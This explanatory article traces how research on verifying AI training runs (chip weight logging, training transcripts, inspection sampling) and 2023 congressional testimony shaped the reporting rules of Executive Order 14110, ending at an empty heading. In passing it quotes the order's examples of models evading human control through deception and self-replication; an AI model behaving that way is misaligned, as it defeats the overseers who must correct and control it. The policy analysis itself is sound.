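# How research on monitoring AI training runs shaped the reporting rules in the October 2023 US Executive Order on AI

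## What did the order require companies to report?

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was a directive on AI policy that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot make new law for private companies, so any requirements for companies had to be based on a statute that Congress had already passed. Much of the order concerned civil rights, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 told the Department of Commerce to make companies report on the largest AI models they were training or planned to train. Commerce also had to make the owners of the largest computing clusters (sets of networked machines that can work on one job together) report those clusters. The official text is *Executive Order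 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal.

### Training runs and how to count them

The models at issue are very large sets of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. A training run computes those numbers from data. For a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with more text for weeks or months, usually on thousands of chips at once.

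All of this is arithmetic, so it can be counted in operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The order distinguishes integer operations, on whole numbers, from floating-point operations, on numbers that a computer stores as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. Most training today uses floating-point operations, but Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this could change. A rule that names both kinds will still work if training shifts to integer operations.

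Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with a rate, the number of operations a machine can perform each second, and section 4.2 uses both. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the chip would perform a total of about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. To reach 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold, 10,000 such chips would have to run at their rated speed for about a year. A real run would take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed in practice.

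For a language model, two figures are enough to estimate training compute: the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens of training text (D), a token being a word or a piece of one. The rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly four more.

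Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this approximation, which they took from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. They wanted to know how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 models to find out, then tested their answer with a new one, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives:

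6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations

Hoffmann and colleagues aimed to match the training budget of an older model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10^23 operations, so the estimate is within about 2%. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the estimate is 5.0 × 10^23, roughly an eighth too low. An error of that size hardly matters for a model like Chinchilla, which used less than a hundredth of 10^26 operations. A company that expected to use 9.5 × 10^25 would need a more careful count.

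A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations at about 17 trillion tokens. A developer might train it on close to that amount, since Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model of this size makes the best use of its training budget at 21.2 trillion tokens, or 1.27 × 10^26 operations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses their ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as its reference point, but stresses that it only gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company may prefer to train one for much longer. A model with 200 billion parameters would cross 10^26 operations at about 83 trillion tokens, and it would count the same as the larger model because the threshold depends on the product of model size and training data.

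Developers have to know these figures early. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that the number of available chips and how long they are available often fix the budget in advance, and that it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run would cost around $70 million, using a chip rental price they call rather optimistic and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A company spending that much plans the run in advance. Training compute appeals to regulators largely because a company can report it before the run starts, whereas it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists.

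Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard way to count the operations used in training. They would count only the main run, known as pre-training, and leave out fine-tuning, the later and usually much smaller rounds of training that shape a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning typically adds about 1% to the total, though they know of one large case at 14% and a small robotics model at 200%. The order doesn't say whether fine-tuning counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that ran the reporting, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) under which "training" includes fine-tuning. BIS also had to specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, since counting the pair as one would halve the total for such work.

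### The duties on developers and cluster owners

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two sets of reporting requirements. One applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order calls potential dual-use foundation models. These companies had to give the federal government "information, reports, or records" on three subjects on an ongoing basis.

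Clause (A) required a company to report any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing such a model. The company also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process from "sophisticated threats". Because the clause covered planned activities, the government could learn of a training run before it happened.

Clause (B) required the company to report who owned the finished model's weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them. Training is the expensive part, but it produces files that a thief could copy to get the model without paying for the run. This is presumably why the drafters asked about possession separately from ownership.

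Clause (C) covers red-teaming: structured attempts to find flaws in a system, often by people who play the part of an attacker. Companies had to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within Commerce, along with whatever they had done to fix the problems. But NIST had 270 days to write its guidance, and the reporting was to start after 90. For the gap, the order listed subjects:

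- help with developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation by the model

On these subjects, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". The clause did not require any testing, so a company that had run no tests on biological weapons had no results to report.

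The duty on cluster owners, in section 4.2(a)(ii), was much shorter and applied more widely. Companies, individuals and any other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. They did not have to report what they ran on it, or for whom.

Commerce could have roughly checked the two sets of reports against each other. If a company reported an enormous cluster but no large model, Commerce would have had reason to ask why, though the explanation might be innocent, since owners also use clusters to run finished models for users and rent out capacity. Section 4.2 did not direct anyone to make this comparison.

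### A definition and three numbers

The order defines a dual-use foundation model mostly by what it can do. The model must be trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the national economy or to public health or safety. The order's examples include making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards.

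This definition would have been hard to use on its own as a trigger for reporting. A company planning a training run cannot know for certain what the model will be able to do, and two companies could reasonably disagree about what "easily modified" means. Section 4.2(b) therefore required Commerce to define technical conditions for the models and clusters subject to reporting, and to update them regularly. Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until Commerce defined those conditions, the order's own numerical thresholds applied.

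The reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used primarily biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences.

The order required companies to report a computing cluster if it met three conditions. Its machines had to be in a single datacenter. They also had to be "transitively connected" by a network running at over 100 gigabits per second, meaning that two machines counted as linked if a chain of such connections ran between them. Finally, the cluster needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that rate, it could in theory do in one second what takes one A100 almost four days, and finish a run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

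The order should have been clearer about how its definition of a dual-use foundation model relates to its technical thresholds. Read literally, section 4.2(b) applies to "any model" above the thresholds, whether or not it is dangerous. BIS wrote in the Federal Register in 2024 that it meant the duties to apply to dual-use foundation models that also met the technical conditions, which suggests that a model had to meet two tests. But its draft regulation required companies to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, and used the definition only to describe what BIS would ask about afterwards. Under that draft, a company would not have to decide whether its model was dangerous before reporting.

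The definition and the interim thresholds did not cover exactly the same models. A model with dangerous abilities that took 10^25 operations to train would fit the definition, but its developer would not have to report it under the interim thresholds. A specialised biology model could exceed the 10^23 threshold without being broad enough to fit the definition. Commerce could fix this mismatch, because the order's numbers applied only until the department chose others. In its 2024 draft, BIS proposed keeping the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds, raising the networking figure for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the single-datacenter condition.

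### What section 4.2 did not contain

Companies did not need a licence to train a model above the threshold. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop or delay a training run, whatever companies reported, and set no safety standard that a model had to meet before release. It did not provide for inspections or require AI chip makers to report their sales or build anything into the hardware. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) placed duties on cloud providers, but those concerned foreign customers.

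Companies had to report on red-teaming and on securing model weights, but the order did not require them to do either. Heim and Koessler list both among the order's requirements in their introduction, but make this distinction in their closer analysis later in the paper. They still think the reporting would push companies hard to act, since no company wants to look irresponsible to a regulator. That seems plausible for a well-known company with a reputation to protect. It would work less well on a company willing to mislead the government, which would be relying on the company's own account. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of foundation models, describes the order as focused on "self-reporting requirements".

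Section 4.2(a) opens by giving its purpose as "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Here "verify" refers to the availability of AI, not the truth of companies' reports. The wording follows from the statute behind the section, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which exists to make sure that American industry can supply the national defense. BIS later explained in its proposed rule that defense manufacturers will need to build these models into their products, so the government has to know how many companies are developing them, whether the models are reliable and how well they would stand up to attack.

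The Act gives the president broader powers than the order used. Section 705 lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony and carry out "inspection of the books, records, and other writings, premises or property" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Section 4.2(a) of the order relied on the power to demand information and did not mention inspection. It is hard to say whether section 705 would have allowed inspectors to examine chips in a datacenter, and critics disputed that the Act could support even the reporting. The penalties were also small for this industry. Someone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, while the computing for a single training run at the threshold would cost about $70 million. The law paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds that even a lawful duty to report large training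 runs "would not necessarily restrict model release".

The government would therefore learn that a training run was coming, but would have to take the company's word for what it involved. Before the order, researchers had proposed that governments count training compute, track chips, and check companies' claims about their training runs against evidence from the hardware. Section 4.2 counts compute and requires companies to report where their large clusters are, but it doesn't provide for checking either against the hardware.

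## What would researchers have had governments check?

Researchers had been working on ways to check AI companies' claims for more than three years before the order, but they asked little of governments at first. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, looked for ways developers could support claims about their own work with evidence. The report had 59 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and three of its ten recommendations were about hardware. One was for industry and academia to develop security features for AI chips. Ordinary processors could already run a program inside a secure enclave, which shields it from the rest of the machine, but specialised AI chips lacked this. Another was for one or more AI labs to measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, because developers had no standard way to count it.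 The third, and the only one for governments, was to fund more computing power at universities so that academics could test companies' claims.

Brundage and colleagues thought that better measurement could also help auditors uncover undisclosed work, by comparing a company's computing power with what it reported using. But they did not want to require comprehensive compute reporting from everyone, because it would be costly and they were unsure whether it could be standardised. They came closest to the later proposals in an appendix on arms control, which calls hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip is a physical object that inspectors can count and track, and it can do only so many operations per second, whereas anyone can copy code or data at almost no cost. Brundage and colleagues describe these ideas as exploratory and say it is unclear what hardware-based checks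 would look like.

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed a much larger role for governments, which would build their own teams and tools for tracking AI instead of calling in experts whenever a problem came up. Most of their examples concern products already on sale, such as testing facial recognition systems for bias. But they also suggested monitoring where large amounts of compute were in use, as an early warning of who was likely to build highly capable systems, and tracking who controlled the chips and the means of making them. Government analysts would measure compute by reading research papers and estimating how much each result had required. A footnote rules out privileged access to companies' internal information, so the analysts would have had little to go on when a developer chose not to publish.

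### A design for catching violations

In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, published *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the most detailed design for checking training runs to appear before the order in October. Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Shavit assumed that some of the organisations being checked would lie if they could get away with it. He thanks Brundage, Avin and Whittlestone, among others, for their comments.

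Shavit's problem is that a datacenter training a useful model looks just like one training a harmful model, since both need the same chips and only the code and data differ. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if run for longer in a different configuration, material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check which of these a country is doing. Shavit wanted a similar system of checks for AI chips. A government could use it on companies within its borders, and rival governments could use it on each other.

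Shavit calls the party that owns the chips the Prover and the party that checks them the Verifier. The Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, meaning that it may gain from breaking a rule but will only do so if it can still appear to comply. The Verifier therefore only has to make discovery likely enough that the Prover won't risk a forbidden training run, which is easier than preventing one. Shavit also wanted companies to be able to keep their models and data secret, and he left personal computers out of the system.

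### What the chip would record

A large model has too many parameters to fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them into portions, called shards, and put one on each chip. Because training updates every shard after each step, any chip's memory contains an up-to-date piece of the model. Shavit proposes using that piece as a fingerprint of the run.

At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip, copy the shard into storage that the owner controls, and compute a hash of the shard. A hash is a short string that a standard formula produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash or find a different file that matches. The firmware would keep the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the Verifier trusts.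 The weights would stay with the owner until inspectors asked for the shard behind a hash, and the inspectors could then use the hash to check whether they had been given the right one.

The snapshots have to come at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could prepare for it. They also have to be rare because the chips in a large run work in step, so when one pauses the others may have to wait. For the calculations, Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

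The Verifier also has to know that the logging firmware is running. Shavit proposes that chipmakers cryptographically sign only firmware that includes the logging, and build chips that run only signed firmware. The chips would confirm this through attestation, a signed statement of which firmware they are running. Nvidia had already used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can get past such protections, so Shavit does not rely on attestation alone.

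The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the firmware could save a copy of the program along with each snapshot, or that the owner could certify in advance where the weights will be. Two years after Shavit's paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, rated on-chip weight logging as of medium feasibility and still one to five years away.

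### What the owner would have to explain

A hash of one shard tells an inspector very little. The inspector does not know how many other shards there were, what data went into the model or how long the run had been going. Shavit would therefore require the owner to keep a training transcript for each run, with three parts:

- M, the settings, including the random seed that fixes the run's supposedly random choices
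- D, the training data, in the order in which the run used it
- W, a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved along the way

M and D together almost completely determine the weights. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible that an owner would struggle greatly to invent a false transcript that produces the exact shard a chip recorded. Every hash inspectors find would need a transcript that accounts for it.

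The obvious way to check a transcript is to repeat the whole run and compare the results. That would cost as much as the original, and the results would not match exactly anyway, because tiny hardware-level differences make two identical runs drift apart. Shavit instead borrows a method called Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way to prove who owns a model. The Verifier picks a few checkpoints, trains from each one for k steps on the recorded data, and accepts that part of the transcript if:

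‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Here W(i+k) is the checkpoint k steps after checkpoint i in the owner's transcript, and W′(i+k) is the checkpoint the Verifier got by retraining. The bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small allowance for hardware noise.

Few companies would hand their data and weights to a government for this, so Shavit proposes a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The owner first gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the real files onto the cluster. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, retrains the chosen segments and outputs either "passed" or "failed". It could also test the finished model's abilities or check the training data for forbidden material, without showing the Verifier the model or the data. Owners would need transcripts for small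 training runs as well as large ones, because an inspector cannot tell from a single shard how big the run was.

All this depends on a test that a false transcript cannot pass, and Shavit did not have one. He named the problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript and defined the requirements for a solution. It must accept honest transcripts with high probability, take the Verifier no more than some modest time J, and ensure that any method of forging a transcript takes at least some very long time F. Proof-of-Learning did not meet these requirements, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. It was also designed for a weaker opponent, someone who falsely claims another person's model. Such a person lacks the original records and has no reason to spend more than the original training cost, whereas an owner hiding a forbidden run has all the records and might be willing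 to spend twice that cost.

Shavit suggests partial remedies. The chip could log a hash of the data and settings at the start of a run, committing the owner to them before anyone knows what the snapshots will contain. He admits that it is not obvious how to do this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data during the run. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

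In July 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to make the checking cheaper. They wrote that Shavit's earlier paper "defines, but does not solve" the transcript problem. Their main tool relies on the fact that a language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and then gradually loses that advantage. They measure it as follows:

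memorisation of a passage = average error on unseen text − error on the passage

In experiments with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and with Pythia models of 70 million and one billion parameters, memorisation of a text peaked, on average, at the checkpoint immediately after the model had seen it. If an owner claims that a stretch of data produced a certain checkpoint and the peak is missing, the Verifier has reason to retrain that segment. The checks caught every attack then known from the research on Proof-of-Learning, and could add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. If that share held at the order's threshold, checking the $70 million run that Heim and Koessler describe would cost about $900,000. Choi and colleagues say their methods are "not provably robust", and they do not expect to catch a transcript that differs from the truth in only a few pieces of data.

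Researchers were still working on this in September 2026. *Training Witnesses* (Liu, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional retraining, and reports tests on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters, whereas a model trained near the 10^26 threshold might have a trillion. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a training run that outsiders can audit in full, and objects that earlier methods, including the one by Choi and colleagues, verify training only probabilistically. A high probability would be enough for Shavit's purposes, since a company that expects to get caught nine times in ten will probably not try to cheat. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that a determined forger would fail.

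### Who owns the chips

Inspectors can only sample from a list, so the design also needs a directory of every AI chip and its owner. Shavit thought this was realistic because so few factories make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide could produce chips with transistors small enough for efficient AI training. An international group of governments would monitor those factories, count their output and follow each batch through cutting and packaging to the final buyer. If chips went missing along the way, the last holder would be responsible. Once the chips reached their buyers, owners would have to report each time they sold or scrapped one. The order required companies to report large clusters, which gave the government a much less detailed list, organised by site and without serial numbers.

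The Verifier would then choose chips at random from the directory and inspect them in the datacenter or at a neutral site. Shavit expected some owners to prefer the neutral site, since AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove and the owner could take out the storage drives first. The inspector would check the serial number to confirm that the owner still had the chip and had not secretly resold it. The inspector would also read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide from a later inspection, especially if the packaging shows whether anyone has opened it.

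Each of these measures would work only in combination with the others. If the chips kept no logs, a company could hand over accurate transcripts of its permitted runs and leave out the forbidden one. The logs, in turn, would be meaningless strings without the transcripts. Neither helps with chips the Verifier doesn't know about, so there has to be a directory of chips. Inspectors have to visit in person because the chips stay in the owner's hands, and the owner could otherwise tamper with the logging undetected.

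### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. A large run uses thousands of them, and finding a single chip with a snapshot from the run is enough. Shavit gives the number of chips to inspect as:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

The symbols are:

- s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
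- p, the probability of catching the run that the Verifier wants to achieve
- H, the number of operations in the run
- a, the number of operations one chip can do in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- C, the number of chips the owner has
- f, the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day
- Tm, the length of a monitoring period in days
- e, the mathematical constant, about 2.718

An owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100-class chips might use some of them for a run of 10^26 operations. Shavit assumes that such a chip does 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day, so the run would need about 1.16 million chip-days. Finishing in 30 days would take about 38,600 chips, or 38.6% of the owner's total. This share is the value of the term H ÷ (a × T × C).

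If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the probability that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Multiplying this by the probability that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run gives a 36.7% chance that the chip both took part and has a snapshot from it. An inspector who checks one chip therefore has a 63.3% chance of finding no such snapshot. That falls to 10.2% with five chips and 6.5% with six. For a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives 5.04 chips, so the inspector would need to check six of the 100,000 every 30 days.

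The paper has a table of inspections per year under the same assumptions. It includes OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and some larger models that Shavit projected from Hoffmann and colleagues' results:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
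| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The last row lists 60 inspections, but the formula gives about 45. Shavit may have replaced log(1 − x) with −x, which would explain the difference. This common approximation is accurate when x is small, so it barely affects the figures for smaller runs, but in the last row x is close to a half. The five or six inspections for a run of 10^26 come from the formula itself, which gives about 61 a year.

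The number of inspections rises steeply as runs get smaller. At 10^23 operations, the order's threshold for models trained on biological sequences, inspectors would have to examine nearly 6,300 of the 100,000 chips every 30 days. This kind of monitoring therefore suits rules about the very largest runs.

A snapshot from early in a run can't prove that the run broke the limit, because the owner could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit's formula therefore covers only runs that go on to at least twice H. To have the same chance of catching a run that ends at 10^26, the Verifier would have to set H at half that, which raises the number of inspections to about 12 every 30 days. Shavit cautiously assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed. A real run would need more chips and so be easier to find. By his calculation, longer runs are only slightly harder to catch, because they need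 fewer chips at a time but give inspectors more chances to look. Even making a run 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

Several owners might contribute chips to a single run, so an international Verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one pool. Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take for runs of about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's main threshold. He assumed ten million chips worldwide, more than five times the number in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each could examine 1,000 a year, the job would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

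The inspections would probably be cheap. But checking six chips a month is enough only if all 100,000 are in the directory and run the logging firmware, and if the owner has a transcript for whatever they were doing. The scheme would also need people to watch the factories and run the neutral clusters, who are not counted among the 232 inspectors.

### What stood in the way

Shavit does not claim that governments could have put this into practice in 2023. The problem of proving a transcript was unsolved, and he concedes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs. Governments might be unable to upgrade or even find these chips. The chips would matter less as newer ones overtook them, but until then they would prevent the system from reliably detecting training runs below a certain size.

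A harder problem is that AI chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for the firmware to tell whether a job was AI training. Until someone found one, owners would need to be able to exempt some of their chips. This would seriously weaken a design meant to catch owners who lie, because it could then show only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips they had agreed to have monitored. Shavit hoped that governments would press owners to include more of their chips over time.

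Researchers have made more progress here than on transcripts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. He considers this ready for use where the datacenter's operator cooperates. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their probe sits outside the chip, so the operator's software does not control the reading. They have yet to show that the method works on other chips or across the thousands of chips in a datacenter.

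The design would not detect small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of an existing model, and it could not stop people from copying a model once it existed. It also assumed that the most dangerous models would still need very large training runs. Shavit acknowledges that researchers disagreed intensely about this.

### Rules that the system could support

Shavit designed a way to check companies' compliance with many possible rules, rather than proposing a particular one, and gave examples of what a government might require. It could ban certain training runs or make companies get approval first, perhaps on condition that they improved their security or gave auditors more access. It could require developers to add safety measures to a model that would otherwise pose a severe risk of accidents. The first item on his list, "reporting requirements on large training runs", is much milder,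 and was meant to make regulators aware of new capabilities or to build confidence between competitors.

He also suggested steps governments and companies could take immediately. Governments could track AI chips better, which they needed to do for export controls anyway, and start building neutral clusters. Companies could publish hashes of their training transcripts and help officials practise inspecting chips in datacenters. Publishing the hashes would show that the method was feasible and give others something to build on, though it would not prove that a company had no undisclosed runs.

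Of the rules on Shavit's list, a government could introduce only the reporting duty without setting up any of this monitoring. But inspectors would then have no logs to check for training runs that a company had not reported.

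## How did the research reach the drafters of the order?

In March 2023, the same month that Shavit published his design, Jason Matheny testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that manages four research centres for the US government, and had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House until June 2022. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he suggested treating AI hardware as critical infrastructure and asked the government to consider "tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what it is being used for".

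Shavit wanted governments to know the same two things and had worked out a method for learning them, whereas Matheny gave the idea a single sentence. Over the next six months, Matheny and others sent Congress and the White House more detailed proposals, which relied much more on companies reporting their own work.

### The proposals of 2023

On 19 April, Matheny presented recommendations for the Department of Defense to the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. It gave more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations and 100 billion parameters as examples of "large". A count of bit operations depends on how many bits each number has, so it is not directly comparable with the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The order later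 relied on the same Act, but made the Department of Commerce responsible for the reporting rules.

Matheny also wanted strong export controls on advanced AI chips, with licences for harmless uses of chips that could be slowed down remotely. He wanted the government to invest in "moon shots", ambitious research that might not pay off, including work on controls embedded in AI chips to prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards. The government could require reporting under existing law, but controls built into chips still had to be invented. In his spoken summary, Matheny left out the numbers and asked for reports on clusters, runs and models "above a certain size", according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

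Two months later, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, presented before the House Science Committee, Matheny (2023) asked for the same reports but changed the threshold for a training run to 10^26 operations, with no mention of bits. He kept the same figures for chips and parameters, and chip controls were still on his list of research moon shots. He no longer named a statute, and he added that developers should assess the risks before training a model and test its safety before deploying it.

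This time he read one number aloud, asking for reports on cases "involving over 10 to the 26th operations" (transcript in House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Anyone following the hearings could therefore have picked up the order's main threshold more than four months before Biden signed it.

Matheny also suggested reaching AI developers through the government's contracts with cloud companies, from which federal agencies buy a lot of computing. He told the House committee that the terms of those contracts might be "one of the highest leverage points of governance", because the government could require a cloud company to impose safety testing on all its customers, including those with no federal contract. He compared this to the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in research. As he described it, an organisation with a federal research contract must hold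 its partners to the rule even if they have no such contract. Section 4.2 did not use federal contracts in this way.

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) also asked the public directly for advice on national priorities for AI. Three researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, replied on 20 July. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) suggested using training compute to decide which models to regulate, since a regulator could work it out in advance and it had been a decent proxy for a model's capabilities.

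With a compute threshold, the government would also know which datacenters to watch, namely those that could perform that many operations within a certain time or budget. But training methods keep improving, Fist and colleagues wrote, so developers would need less and less compute to build a model with the same dangerous abilities. They therefore wanted the government to set flexible, near-term thresholds in consultation with technical experts. Section 4.2(b) of the order similarly set provisional thresholds that Commerce could change.

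Fist and colleagues wanted datacenter owners to submit reports, meet minimum cybersecurity standards, and check the identity of anyone using large amounts of compute. They wanted outside evaluators to help assess AI companies' models, because the companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own. They also asked Congress for a new regulator for the most capable models, with the authority to enforce minimum standards. Their summary of recommendations does not mention checks built into chips.

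The last of these proposals before the order came on 19 September, when Jeff Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND who had also worked at OSTP and on the National Security Council. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six recommendations, which he said built on Matheny's earlier testimony. Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would have to report and secure them, and know who was running very large computations on them. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect the models from theft.

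Alstott also wanted an independent assessment of these large models before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. If a model was not safe enough, the government could hold it back until the developer fixed the problem. He described this to the senators as giving "a green light or a red light" (transcript, Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). His other recommendations were a safe harbour for sharing safety problems and two measures on synthetic DNA.

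Others at the hearing discussed controls in chips, which Alstott had not asked for. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, wanted all AI hardware, "in time", to run only fundamentally safe systems. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), answered that he knew of "no clear direction of how that could even be implemented", but he thought it was worth researching.

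| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, 8 March | AI hardware in general, no figure | Possible tracking of where hardware goes and its use | Not specified |
| Matheny, 19 April | More than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 bit operations or 100 billion parameters | Report clusters, training runs and models | None on the reports; cloud companies with defense contracts screen customers |
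| Matheny, 22 June | More than 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations or 100 billion parameters | The same reports, plus risk assessment before training and tests before deployment | None on the reports; cloud companies with federal contracts screen customers |
| Fist and colleagues, 20 July | A compute threshold, and datacenters able to reach it | Security standards and customer checks at datacenters; risk assessments by developers | Outside evaluators and a new regulator |
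| Alstott, 19 September | Clusters of more than 10,000 chips; models above 10^26 operations | Report and secure clusters, screen their users, protect models from theft | Independent assessment, with power to hold a model back |
| The order, 30 October | Models above 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Report | None in section 4.2 |

Neither Matheny nor Alstott cites Shavit or any other research on checking training runs in these testimonies. They may well have known the work, since few people in Washington were thinking about training compute in 2023. There is no direct documented link between the research and RAND's recommendations, but the two strongly resemble each other in the parts about counting compute and finding the large clusters, which were also the parts that needed no new technology.

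### Contacts with the White House

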